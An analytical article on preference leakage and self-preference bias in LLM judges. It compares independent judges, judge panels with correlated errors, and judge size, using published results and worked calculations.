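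The first version also suggested that leakage shows most when two students are about equally good, because the judge then has little else to base its choice on. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the near-zero PLS for the GPT-4o and LLaMA pair. Their Mistral students were more evenly matched on AlpacaEval than those of LLaMA and Gemini, a pair with a PLS of 19.8%.

The paper plots individual verdicts only for the three original judges, so LLaMA-3.3 and Claude can't be examined in the same way. Judging from the scores, it seems more likely that LLaMA-3.3 has little bias towards its own students than that it shares the preferences of both GPT-4o and Claude. Each of those two had a low PLS when paired with LLaMA-3.3. If a low PLS always meant shared preferences, they should also agree fairly well with each other, but their PLS as a pair was 10.4% with Mistral students and 11.7% with Qwen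 students.

### Is an independent judge closer to human opinion?

Three annotators compared the students' answers to 100 AlpacaEval questions, and their labels settle some of this, at least for those questions. Each row below shows how often the annotators and the judges preferred the first student named. All the students are Mistral models.

| Students compared | Annotators | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3 | Gemini-1.5 | Independent judge |
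|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's and Gemini's | 53.0% | 58.4% | 49.4% | 40.2% | LLaMA-3.3 |
| GPT-4o's and LLaMA's | 62.0% | 67.8% | 72.1% | 76.2% | Gemini-1.5 |
| LLaMA's and Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 39.0% | 17.1% | GPT-4o |

Gemini overrated its own student by 12.8 points when comparing it with GPT-4o's and by 18.9 points when comparing it with LLaMA's. GPT-4o overrated its own student by 5.4 and 5.8 points in its two comparisons. LLaMA-3.3 overrated its student by 3 points in one comparison and underrated it by 10.1 in the other. This ranking of the judges matches the order of bias that Li and colleagues report.

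The standard advice to use a judge from another model family worked for the comparison between GPT-4o's and Gemini's students, where leakage was strongest. LLaMA-3.3, which had no student in that comparison, came within 3.6 points of the human annotators, closer than either related judge. Its verdict would have been informative even without human labels. On the full benchmark, it gave GPT-4o's student 49.5% of the wins. Gemini's figure differed from this by 12.7 points in one direction and GPT-4o's by 5.6 points in the other. These gaps suggest that Gemini was the more biased judge, and the annotators' labels imply much the same split of bias between the two.

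In the other two contests the advice did not work. Gemini, the independent judge of GPT-4o's and LLaMA's students, was further from the annotators than either related judge. GPT-4o, the independent judge of LLaMA's and Gemini's students, was 10 points off, which was closer than Gemini but further than LLaMA. Over the whole table, the independent and related judges both missed the annotators' figure by an average of 9.3 points.

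That equality is partly luck, given how uncertain a win rate on 100 questions is. But the table gives no sign that independent judges were more accurate in general. They lack a systematic bias towards the model that learned from them, but they can still be strongly biased against another model's style. Gemini gave LLaMA's student far fewer wins than the annotators did, whichever student it was compared with, and GPT-4o did the same to Gemini's student. GPT-4o's bias against Gemini's student explains its apparent preference for LLaMA better than a real preference would, because GPT-4o underrated LLaMA's student when the opponent was GPT-4o's own student.

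The labels also show that the judges were wrong despite the near-zero PLS. All three rated GPT-4o's student above LLaMA's by more than the annotators did. GPT-4o's error was 5.8 points in favour of its own student, and LLaMA-3.3's was 10.1 points against its own. PLS is based on disagreement between these two judges, so it missed errors that went in the same direction. A developer who took their agreement as proof of a fair result would have overstated the win rate of GPT-4o's student by 6 to 10 points on these questions.

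Using an independent judge also has a practical limit, because whether a judge is independent depends on which students are being compared. LLaMA-3.3 is independent when the students come from GPT-4o and Gemini, but not once a LLaMA student is added to the leaderboard. If a leaderboard includes students from every major family, every judge from those families is related to at least one student.

### Separating the judge that trains from the judge that tests

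A developer who uses a judge during training faces a similar problem, since a model tuned to one judge's scores will score well with that judge. *Mitigating Preference Leakage via Strict Estimator Separation for Normative Generative Ranking* (2026) proposes using one judge for all the training signal and another, from a different family, for only the final test scores. The researchers don't use the second judge to decide when to stop training, which settings to choose or how to word the prompts. This goes further than changing judges at the end. If a developer compares ten versions of a model with GPT-4o and keeps the best, that version is already fitted to GPT-4o's preferences, even if the training data contains no text by GPT-4o.

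The researchers applied the rule to a ranking task. Gemma-2-9B wrote children's stories for every combination of seven ages, seven morals and seven cultural settings, and 33,052 stories passed the initial checks. The researchers wanted to build a small model to rank the stories for one combination by how deeply they drew on its culture. LLaMA-3.1-8B scored each story from 1 to 5 for training, and Yi-1.5-9B scored the same stories for the test.

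The Yi judge returned no valid score for 25.8% of the stories, and the LLaMA judge for 33.0%. The researchers kept only the 17,965 stories (54% of the collection) with valid scores from both. The comparison between ranking methods is fair because every method sorts the same stories, but these stories may not be typical of the collection, for instance if the judges tended to fail on texts that were hard to assess.

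They measured success with nDCG@5, which compares the top five stories in a ranking with the best possible five according to Yi. A story with grade $r$ counts for $2^r-1$, weighted less the lower it ranks, and a perfect ranking scores 1. The main results and the separate significance tests should show the same margin for each method over a random order, which scored 0.571.

| Ranking method | nDCG@5 | Gain over random, from that score | Gain over random, in the significance tests |
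|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching (BM25) | 0.615 | 0.044 | 0.044 |
| LLaMA's own scores | 0.689 | 0.118 | 0.118 |
| Large ranker trained on LLaMA's scores | 0.577 | 0.006 | 0.007 |
| Small ranker distilled from the large one | 0.771 | 0.200 | 0.384 |

The main results and the significance tests agree for every method except the distilled ranker, whose score is the paper's central finding. The tests imply a score of about 0.955 for it, whether one works back from random order, keyword matching or LLaMA's scores. The disagreement is worse on a second measure, ERR@5, where the main results put the distilled ranker well below random order (0.614 against 0.817) and the tests put it 0.119 above.

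The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. It describes the distilled ranker in one place as trained on the stories and in another as an off-the-shelf model without that training, so the two sets of results may come from different models with the same name. The gain of 0.200 is the safer figure because a breakdown by the number of stories per query gives similar scores (0.744 to 0.776).

For preference leakage, the bigger gap is that the researchers did not measure the inflation they set out to avoid. They computed every effectiveness score from Yi's labels. If they had also scored the same rankings with LLaMA's labels, the difference in each method's gain would have given a first estimate of how much a single-judge design inflates the result. The work shows how to keep two judges separate and that some of what a ranker learns from LLaMA also improves its scores under Yi's labels, but it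 doesn't show how much inflation the separation prevented.

We also can't tell how much of that agreement reflects cultural insight. Within a query, the rank correlation between LLaMA's scores and Yi's was about 0.3, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Even this modest agreement could come partly from both models favoring the same surface features. The two models also aren't fully independent, because 01.AI built the Yi models on the Llama architecture, although it trained them from scratch.

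### Hidden relations between brands

Developers who train their own student know which model generated its training data, but usually not what the generator or the judge was trained on. If one company trained its model on another's output without disclosing it, the inheritance results suggest that using one company's model as the generator and the other's as the judge could still cause leakage. For other people's models on a public leaderboard, even the generator is usually unknown.

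One could try to infer the relation from the text. Wadhwa and colleagues came closest to what a leaderboard would need, using recurring grammatical patterns to identify a student's generator correctly 50 to 70% of the time. But their classifier chose from five candidates, and each student had learned from exactly one of them. A commercial model may have learned from several generators and a great deal of human writing, and the true source may not be among the candidates. Since the method often failed even under favourable conditions, it can raise suspicion about a judge, but a negative result can't rule out a relation.

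In *Distillation Quantification for Large Language Models*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) estimated how heavily a model had drawn on others, rather than looking for a particular source. One test tried to get models to contradict themselves about their identity, for example by claiming to come from a different developer. Another compared their answers with GPT-4o's. Most of the well-known models tested showed high degrees of distillation, with Claude, Gemini and ByteDance's Doubao as the exceptions.

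A model that claims to be ChatGPT may not have been deliberately trained on OpenAI's answers, because the web is full of ChatGPT transcripts and any model trained on recent web text will have been trained on some. This matters less for choosing a judge than it might seem, since the transcripts could have shaped the model's style whether or not the developer wanted them in the training data. The finding is also a reason not to assume that open models from different companies are independent of OpenAI's judges.

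### Unrelated models with similar habits

Two models with no common ancestor and no common training text might still make the same mistakes and prefer the same answers. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured this similarity from the models' behaviour alone.

Raw agreement is a poor measure, because two accurate models agree on most questions simply by being right. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), therefore subtracts the agreement one would expect from accuracy alone:

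$$
\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\mathrm{obs}}-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}{1-c_{\mathrm{exp}}}
$$

Here $c_{\mathrm{obs}}$ is the observed probability that two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, and $c_{\mathrm{exp}}$ is the probability for two models with the same accuracies but independent errors. If two models with independent errors are each right on 80% of four-option questions, they will both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong option about 1.3% of the time, so the expected agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of the questions, $\kappa_p$ is about 0.42. A value of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means identical behaviour.

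Goel and colleagues then had language models judge other models' answers to questions with known solutions. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' actual accuracy. Self-preference looks like the extreme case of this, since no model is more similar to a judge than the judge itself, and family preference would be a milder case. A judge from another family will therefore be less biased on average, but only because it is usually less similar to the model it judges, and particular pairs of models can be exceptions.

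Developers can therefore check a judge's similarity to the generator as well as its model family. Calculating CAPA requires only the models' answers, or ideally the probabilities behind them, and no knowledge of their training data. Between two judges of equal ability, the one less similar to the generator would be the better choice. Whether this applies to preference leakage is still a guess, because CAPA compares mistakes on multiple-choice questions, while leakage seems to occur largely through style and format. Two models could make different mistakes but write very similar prose.

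Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models get more capable. If that trend has continued, independent judges are hardest to find among the strongest models. These models may already share some preferences. In the medical study by Ansari and colleagues, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher on average, after adjustment for the question, the judge and the model that wrote the answer. The extra length may have added useful detail, but if it was padding, a judge from another family would have rewarded it too.

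## Is a panel of judges better than one independent judge?

A developer who can't find one trustworthy judge can combine the verdicts of several. A panel dilutes the bias of a single related judge and reduces the risk of relying on a bad one. But it can't remove a preference that all its members share, and judges from different companies make many of the same mistakes.

### How panels combine verdicts

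The simplest panel averages its judges' scores or win rates, so its bias is the average of their biases. Suppose one of three judges is related to a student's generator and raises the student's score by 18 points, while the other two are unbiased. The panel's score is then 18/3 = 6 points too high.

When three judges decide by majority vote, the related judge determines the outcome only where the other two disagree. Suppose its bias flips 18% of its verdicts in the student's favour. If the other two disagree on 30% of comparisons and the flips are spread evenly across all comparisons, the student gains 0.3 × 18 = 5.4 points. But a biased judge is more likely to flip its verdict when two answers are close in quality, and the other judges tend to disagree on the same comparisons. If every flip fell where the other two disagree, the student would gain the full 18 points, even though the related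 judge has only a third of the votes.

### Keep, balance or exclude a related judge?

Keeping a related judge on the panel and relying on the other judges to dilute its bias works to some extent. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* tested a majority vote of five judges from five families on instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. The vote was at least as accurate as the individual judges and reduced self-preference, but did not eliminate it. Including accurate judges contributed more to the improvement than mixing families did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, used three of the models it was testing as judges and found no strong sign that they favoured their own families.

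In *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific requests to AI agents, a panel of three judges failed to dilute the bias of one judge. Two of the judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5, were also contestants. GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge to rank GPT-5.6 Sol first. It gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 6.40, while the other judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. GPT-5.6 Sol's scores determined the top of the combined ranking.

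A balanced panel has one judge from each contestant's family, so every contestant gets a lift from its related judge. The lifts cancel only if they are equal. In the balanced four-family panel of Awuni and colleagues, they ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma. A quarter of each lift remains in the mean of four judges, so Gemma would still gain about 1.25 points on Llama. Dropping one family from the panel changed 2.2 to 13.4% of outcomes, and a panel in which one judge shared a family with one contestant changed 18.5%. Balancing by family also doesn't account for judges and contestants that are related only through training data.

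Excluding the related judge from cases involving its students removes all 6 points in the worked example, but leaves one fewer judge for those cases. In *K-Bench*, however, dropping only the scores that GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself would have kept its low score for Claude Opus 5, which lowered Claude's mean from 8.22 to 7.61. The researchers recommend excluding contestants from the panel entirely, or adding enough neutral judges that the contestants can't form a majority.

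Partial exclusion also gives contestants different panels. If one judge gives 6 on average and two give 8, an ordinary contestant averages 7.3, but the strict judge's student averages 8.0 for work of the same quality. Subtracting each judge's average before combining the scores largely removes this difference.

The human labels that Li and colleagues collected for their Mistral students allow a small test of excluding related judges. Each contest had two related judges, so excluding both leaves only the independent one. The table compares that judge with the mean of all three. Percentages are win rates for the first student named.

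| Students compared | Annotators | Independent judge alone | Mean of all three judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's and Gemini's | 53.0% | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o's and LLaMA's | 62.0% | 76.2% | 72.0% |
| LLaMA's and Gemini's | 36.0% | 46.0% | 34.0% |

The independent judge missed the annotators' figure by 9.3 points on average, while the full panel missed it by 5.2. Keeping the related judges helped because their errors sometimes had opposite signs and partly cancelled. In the contest between GPT-4o's and LLaMA's students, all three judges erred in the same direction, and averaging left the panel 10 points off. This evidence is only suggestive because it comes from three contests and 100 questions. The result also doesn't apply when only one of the two students has a related judge on the panel, because there is no opposite bias to offset that judge's.

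### The original jury study

In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) proposed a diverse panel as an alternative to GPT-4, which was then the usual judge. Their panel had three smaller models from different developers: Cohere's Command R, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-3.5.

On question-answering tasks, each judge decided whether an answer contained the reference answer, and the panel's verdict was the majority vote. The researchers compared these verdicts with those of human annotators using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On the open-ended questions of Arena-Hard, they averaged the judges' scores and compared the resulting ranking of models with the ranking from human votes.

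| Test | GPT-4 | Best panel member | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (kappa) | 0.627 | 0.749 | 0.763 |
| TriviaQA (kappa) | 0.841 | 0.902 | 0.906 |
| HotpotQA (kappa) | 0.830 | 0.873 | 0.867 |
| Arena-Hard (Pearson correlation) | 0.817 | 0.883 | 0.917 |

The panel beat GPT-4 on every test and cost seven to eight times less. It only barely beat its own best member on two of the question-answering sets, and was slightly behind that member on HotpotQA. GPT-4 did poorly partly because of its instructions. Telling it not to overthink raised its kappa on Natural Questions to 0.725.

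The panel's errors varied less from model to model than its members' errors did. On questions that took several steps to answer, Verga and colleagues measured the gap between each judge's accuracy score for a model and the human score. The standard deviation of these gaps across models was 2.2 points for the panel and 6.1 for GPT-3.5, the least consistent judge. On one of the two datasets, models got their most inflated scores when they judged themselves. The panel still included judges related to the models being scored, so its smaller spread is evidence that a panel dilutes self-preference. The study didn't include student models trained on a judge's answers.

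### The effective number of judges

Averaging works best when judges make unrelated mistakes. Suppose each of $n$ judges has an error with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $r$. The variance of their mean error is

$$
\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+(n-1)r\bigr]=\sigma^2\left[r+\frac{1-r}{n}\right]
$$

A panel of $m$ fully independent judges would have variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

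$$
n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}
$$

Three judges with $r=0.6$ are equivalent to $3/2.2\approx1.4$ independent ones. Adding more doesn't help much because only the part of the variance specific to each judge shrinks as $n$ grows. The shared part, $r\sigma^2$ in the variance equation, stays the same, so even an unlimited number of judges with $r=0.6$ is equivalent to only $1/0.6\approx1.7$ independent ones.

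The formula can also make a panel look better than it is. If every judge overrates a student by 10 points on every question, the panel's mean is also 10 points too high, but this constant error doesn't affect $r$, which depends only on how errors vary between questions. A panel of judges that all learned from GPT output could therefore have a fairly high effective number and still favour GPT's students.

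### How correlated are real judges?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) explains that a judge marks a wrong answer correct when it would have given the same answer itself. Judges in the study therefore inflated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider. A second judge with the same misconception would also mark the wrong answer correct.

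*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much correlated errors weaken a panel. Nine judges from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A judgment counted as correct if it matched the majority label of 100 people. The mean correlation between judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was correct 72.0% of the time, whereas independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%.

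Choosing judges from different families hardly helped. Errors correlated at about 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them, and the three most similar pairs were all from different families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were the most similar, at 0.60. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each family, the effective number of judges fell to 1.93. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) likewise found that mixing families does not by itself make errors independent when the judges share a prompt.

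Larger panels have the same limit. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) used 32 judges on the same three sets of language tasks as Kohli and got 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. Replacing up to two of the most accurate members of a five- or seven-judge panel with individually weaker models raised the paper's measure of diversity by 25 to 56%, but raised accuracy by only 0.1 to 1.1 points. Gains that small are partly luck when they come from a search through thousands of panels.

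The strongest current judges are among the most similar in the errors they make. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers with known preferences. The judges' errors correlated at 0.56 on general questions and 0.60 on safety questions, so three judges from three companies provide about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. This fits Goel and colleagues' earlier finding that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve.

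Adding weaker open models to a panel of six frontier judges raised the panel's effective number of judges on the general questions from 1.88 to 3.83. The weaker judges made different mistakes but also more of them, and accuracy rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three-company panel was more accurate, at 93.3%.

Better voting rules haven't solved the problem of errors that judges share. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and a standard method that infers each judge's error rates from the votes. The stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and one with independent votes. *CARE* (2026) instead models hidden factors that influence all the judges, such as a preference for length or formality. This targets the right problem, but separating a shared preference from real quality requires assumptions that can't be confirmed from the votes alone.

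Correlated votes also make results look more certain than they are. Ten judges voting on 100 questions produce 1,000 votes but not 1,000 independent observations. Hossain and colleagues drew many such samples from one set of questions. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, compared with 52% for a test that counted each question once. Margins of error should therefore be based on the number of questions.

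### Is a panel worth the cost?

A panel is usually no better than the best single judge. In Kohli's study, the best judge was 0.2 points behind the panel on one dataset, but 6.5, 2.5 and 2.8 points ahead on the other three. For six of the nine judges, removing that judge alone would have improved the panel's accuracy.

But identifying the best judge takes human labels. Without them, it's fairer to compare the panel with a judge picked at random. On the dataset where the panel scored 72.0%, it beat its members' average of 67.5%. But on the safety questions, the panel of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 scored 68.0%, below its members' average of 71%.

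The panel in the jury study was cheap because it replaced one expensive judge with three cheap ones. Three frontier judges cost about three times as much as one. With 1.4 effective votes between them, they reduce the typical random judging error by only about 16%. A developer with some human labels would do better to use the labels to choose an accurate independent judge. Without labels, a panel of three to five capable judges, none related to a contestant, is a reasonable safeguard. There is little reason to use more, since five judges gave 90% of the effective votes that Kohli got from nine.

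### When disagreement is a warning

A panel also shows where its judges disagree, which a single judge can't do. In Kohli's study, the majority was right on 90.9% of the items where all nine judges agreed and on 63.1% of the rest. Sending the split items to human annotators would therefore focus their work where the panel is less reliable. In the rubric study, removing criteria on which judges often disagreed reduced self-preference.

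For detecting preference leakage, the pattern of disagreement between judges matters more than the amount. Judges may disagree because a question is hard or ambiguous, but those disagreements should not favour any particular student. If each judge gives its own student a higher win rate than the other judges do, as GPT-4o and Gemini did, leakage is a likely explanation. A single outlier, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's score for Claude Opus 5, is also a reason to look at the answers before averaging the scores.

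Agreement among judges is much weaker evidence that a result is fair than it would be if their errors were independent. Kohli's judges were wrong on 9.1% of the items where they all agreed, against roughly 0.02% if their errors had been independent. A small group of similar judges can also produce a wrong majority. Removing one cluster of judges with correlated errors corrected 104 of the 319 wrong majorities in one of Hossain and colleagues' datasets, although that count leaves out any correct majorities the removal would have made wrong.

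A low correlation between votes doesn't rule out such a group. Hossain and colleagues relabelled pairs so that the answer backed by judges with a strong position bias (a preference for answers in a particular position) counted as wrong. As the relabelled share rose from 5% to 20%, the accuracy of the verdicts with the strongest support fell from 90% to 79%. Yet at 20%, the correlation between votes had fallen from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of judges had risen from 3.4 to 6.0.

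## Are larger judges more stable, and are they less biased?

Xie recommends larger judges on the grounds that they are more stable, which could mean four things. A stable judge might give the same verdict when the question is repeated, keep its verdict when the two answers swap places, agree with people or with a known right answer, or treat answers from itself and related models like any others. Larger judges are usually more accurate, and in some model families they are also less affected by answer order. There is little evidence that they favour their own or related models' answers less, and this bias matters most for preference leakage.

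None of this evidence measures preference leakage itself. Li and colleagues came closest when they replaced Gemini-1.5-flash with the larger Gemini-1.5-pro, but that also made the judge less closely related to the generator. It is still unclear whether a larger judge favours its students less, and studies of self-preference offer only indirect evidence.

### Why a stable judge can still be wrong

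Let $w$ be the win rate that people would give a student and $\hat w$ the win rate that a judge reports. The judge's mean squared error has two parts:

$$
\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat w-w)^2\right]=\left(\mathbb{E}[\hat w]-w\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\hat w)
$$

The first part is the squared bias, which stays the same however often the test is repeated. The second is the variance, which comes from the choice of questions and from randomness in the judge's verdicts.

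On AlpacaEval 2.0's 805 questions, a win rate near 50% has a sampling error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/805}$, or about 1.8 percentage points. If the judge overrates the student by 10 points, the typical total error is $\sqrt{10^2+1.8^2}\approx10.2$ points. Using four times as many questions would halve the sampling error, but the total would fall only to 10.0 points.

A more repeatable judge wouldn't help either. When every verdict is a win or a loss, the sampling error on randomly drawn questions depends only on the win rate and the number of questions. A judge that always repeats its verdicts has the same 1.8-point error as one that partly guesses, because a different set of questions would still give a different result. Repeatability only makes reruns on the same questions agree, which can make a biased score look more trustworthy than it is.

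### Repetition and answer order

Lowering a judge's temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is, can make its verdicts more repeatable. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, set the temperature to 0 for all the models they tested, so their results can't show whether larger judges have less random variation. Larger judges plausibly repeat their verdicts more reliably, but this is not established.

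The evidence on answer order is better. Yang and colleagues showed each judge pairs of similarly good answers by other models, once in each order, and counted how often it chose a designated answer both times. The designation did not depend on the judge's preferences, so a judge that never changed its choice would score about 0.5. Doubling the published rates therefore gives a rough estimate of how often each judge chose the same answer in both orders. In a separate test, the judges picked the better of two answers that differed clearly in quality.

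| Judge | Same choice in both orders (estimate) | Picked the clearly better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion parameters | 1% | 51% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16% | 77% |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion | 54% | 84% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 84% | 78% |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 83% | 81% |

The larger Llama models did much better, but they come from different releases, so size may not explain all of the gain. Doubling the size of Gemma 3 made almost no difference. The smaller Gemma was far more consistent than a Llama model about six times its size, so size is a poor guide when comparing judges from different families.

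*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also found little difference between two Gemini 2.5 models, Pro and the cheaper Flash. Each model judged 400 pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders, and Soumik recorded a tie whenever the two verdicts differed. Pro had ties on 14% of the pairs and Flash on 13%. These figures include pairs that a model called a tie both times, so they are upper limits on how often each model changed its verdict.

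### Larger judges are usually more accurate

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports the longest series of judge sizes. Eleven open models from three families compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions, on mathematics, general knowledge and programming, all had answers that a program could check. The researchers measured the judges' accuracy on the cases where exactly one of the two answers was right.

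Between the smallest Qwen2.5 judge (3 billion parameters) and the largest (72 billion), accuracy rose from 54.1% to 92.4% in mathematics, from 47.3% to 78.1% in general knowledge and from 49.3% to 76.7% in programming. Larger models weren't always more accurate, however. In mathematics, the 14-billion model scored 73.8%, below the 7-billion model's 82.7%. In programming, the 27-billion Gemma 2 judge did worse than the 9-billion one.

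A newer model of the same size can also be a better judge. Llama 3.3 was 79.8% accurate in general knowledge and Llama 3.1 was 70.1% accurate, although both had 70 billion parameters. In all three subjects, models that answered more questions correctly themselves also tended to be better judges, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.90. A developer can therefore learn more from testing whether a candidate judge can do the task than from its parameter count.

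Human opinion is the standard for judging open-ended questions. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that stronger judges' scores generally correlated better with human scores. But the difference can be small between models in the same family. With a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the human label on 66.0% of Soumik's MT-Bench comparisons, and Flash agreed on 63.5%.

### When is self-preference justified?

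A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better. Chen and colleagues could separate justified from harmful self-preference because they knew which answers were right. Their measure of harmful self-preference is how often a judge prefers its own answer when that answer is wrong and the other is right:

$$
P(\text{judge prefers its own answer}\mid\text{own answer wrong, other answer right})
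$$

Among the Qwen2.5 judges, this rate generally rose with size.

| Parameters | Mathematics | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 57.5% | 53.7% | 46.6% |
| 7 billion | 56.9% | 63.6% | 47.7% |
| 14 billion | 59.5% | 68.4% | 53.6% |
| 32 billion | 71.0% | 76.0% | 50.2% |
| 72 billion | 86.2% | 73.5% | 62.7% |

The largest judge still made fewer harmful choices overall because its own answers were rarely wrong. When it preferred its own answer and only one of the two answers was right, its choice was correct 97.3% of the time in mathematics, 84.1% in general knowledge and 85.1% in programming. For the 3-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 84.0%, 41.2% and 49.1%.

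That is reassuring only if the judge is much better than its opponents, as it was for most of the seven. When the 72-billion-parameter judge preferred its own answer to that of GPT-4o, the strongest opponent, it was right only 45.0% of the time in general knowledge and 40.0% in programming. Developers often need a judge to separate models of similar ability, and for that these figures are a better guide than the averages.

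The 86.2% rate in mathematics is less reliable than it looks. It is an average over seven opponents, and the rates against five of them are exactly 100%, which suggests that each of those rates is based on very few cases. The rates against the other two, GPT-4o and Mistral Small, were 53.3% and 50.0%.

Comparing judges this way also has a more general problem. A strong model's mistakes tend to be on the hardest questions, where it might prefer any convincing wrong answer, whoever wrote it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by replacing the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. If the judge preferred the replacement just as often, its original choice was not evidence of self-preference. When they reran four earlier studies with this control, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

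The AlpacaEval results include six sizes of Qwen2.5. The middle column shows the average probability each judge gave to voting for its own losing answers. The right-hand column shows how much higher this probability was than for other models' losing answers.

| Parameters | Preference for own losing answers | Excess over other models' losing answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | -0.2 points |
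| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | -0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | -2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest judges were close to guessing, so they often chose their own losing answers but had no special preference for them. The 32-billion-parameter judge made this mistake less than half as often, but about half of its remaining preference for those answers depended on their being its own. In this series, larger judges had a lower overall error rate, but a larger share of their error was systematic. Testing on more questions can average out a small judge's guesses, but it won't remove a large judge's preference for its own answers.

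A panel of three language models decided which answers were better, so any preference that the panel shared with a judge would have distorted these results. If the excess comes from a familiar style, it might extend to students that learned that style, but Roytburg and colleagues measured only judges' bias towards their own answers.

The older, weaker Claude models that Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested also showed hardly any self-preference, unlike Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but those models differ from Sonnet in more than size.

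Asking the judge to reason before its verdict sometimes mattered more than the judge's size. In mathematics, it reduced harmful self-preference from 56.9% to 19.3% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen judge, but only from 71.0% to 56.2% for the 32-billion-parameter one. After applying their control, Roytburg and colleagues found limited evidence that reasoning helped, so some of the improvement probably came from better judging in general.

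### Does capability reduce self-preference?

Yang and colleagues compared 20 models, ranging in size from 3 billion to hundreds of billions of parameters. Each model answered 100 questions from AlpacaEval. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were not among the 20, scored every answer from 0 to 10. The researchers treated two answers as equally good if their average scores differed by at most 0.25.

Each model then compared its own answers with equally good ones in both orders. Let $\rho$ be the share of pairs in which it chose its own answer both times. Let $\rho_{\mathrm{null}}$ be the share in which it chose a designated answer both times when neither answer was its own. Its self-preference is

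$$
\beta=\rho-\rho_{\mathrm{null}}
$$

The scores ranged from 0.307 for LongCat-Flash-Chat, a model with 560 billion parameters, to -0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which usually preferred other models' answers. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, nine favoured those of others and three showed no clear preference.

More capable judges were not reliably less biased. Of the thirteen models that could pick a clearly better answer at least 80% of the time, six favoured their own answers by more than 0.08, four favoured others' answers by more than 0.08, and only three fell in between. A model's self-preference also had no clear relation to the quality of its answers.

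Within model families, larger judges didn't consistently have self-preference scores closer to zero. The score was 0.181 for the 12-billion Gemma and 0.152 for the 27-billion one, a difference that could easily be chance. The three Llama models' scores moved away from zero as size increased, from -0.001 to -0.060 and then -0.151. But the smallest Llama almost never chose the same answer when the two were shown in both orders, so this measure could hardly have detected a bias in it. Its near-zero score is a sign of that inconsistency and isn't evidence of fairness. The paper's conclusion that stronger models often have more bias partly reflects this limitation.

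Subtracting $\rho_{\mathrm{null}}$ doesn't fully remove general preferences, such as one for long answers, although Yang and colleagues say it does. The designated answer is as likely to be the shorter one as the longer one, so a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them would still appear to favour itself. This matters less for preference leakage, where a judge's preference for its own style is part of the problem.

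Some of the paired answers probably also differed in quality. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, more than twice the 0.25-point limit. If two paired answers were not equally good, a judge that scored them correctly would look biased. Claude's negative score might partly reflect a correct assessment of its own answers.

Yang and colleagues tried a different prompt on four models with strong self-preference. The judge had to choose the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the answer chosen on most of these criteria won. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average, but it fell by 69.9% in LongCat-Flash-Chat. It must therefore have fallen by only about 10 to 19% on average in the other three, depending on how the researchers calculated the overall figure.

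### Can a cheaper judge match a frontier judge?

Soumik tested nine ways of reducing bias on five judges. The most successful combined three of them, with the judge scoring both answers against a rubric, reasoning step by step and judging the pair in both orders. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed with the human label on 71.0% of the 400 MT-Bench comparisons, at about $0.001 per evaluation. Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the three frontier judges, reached 69.5% at about $0.015.

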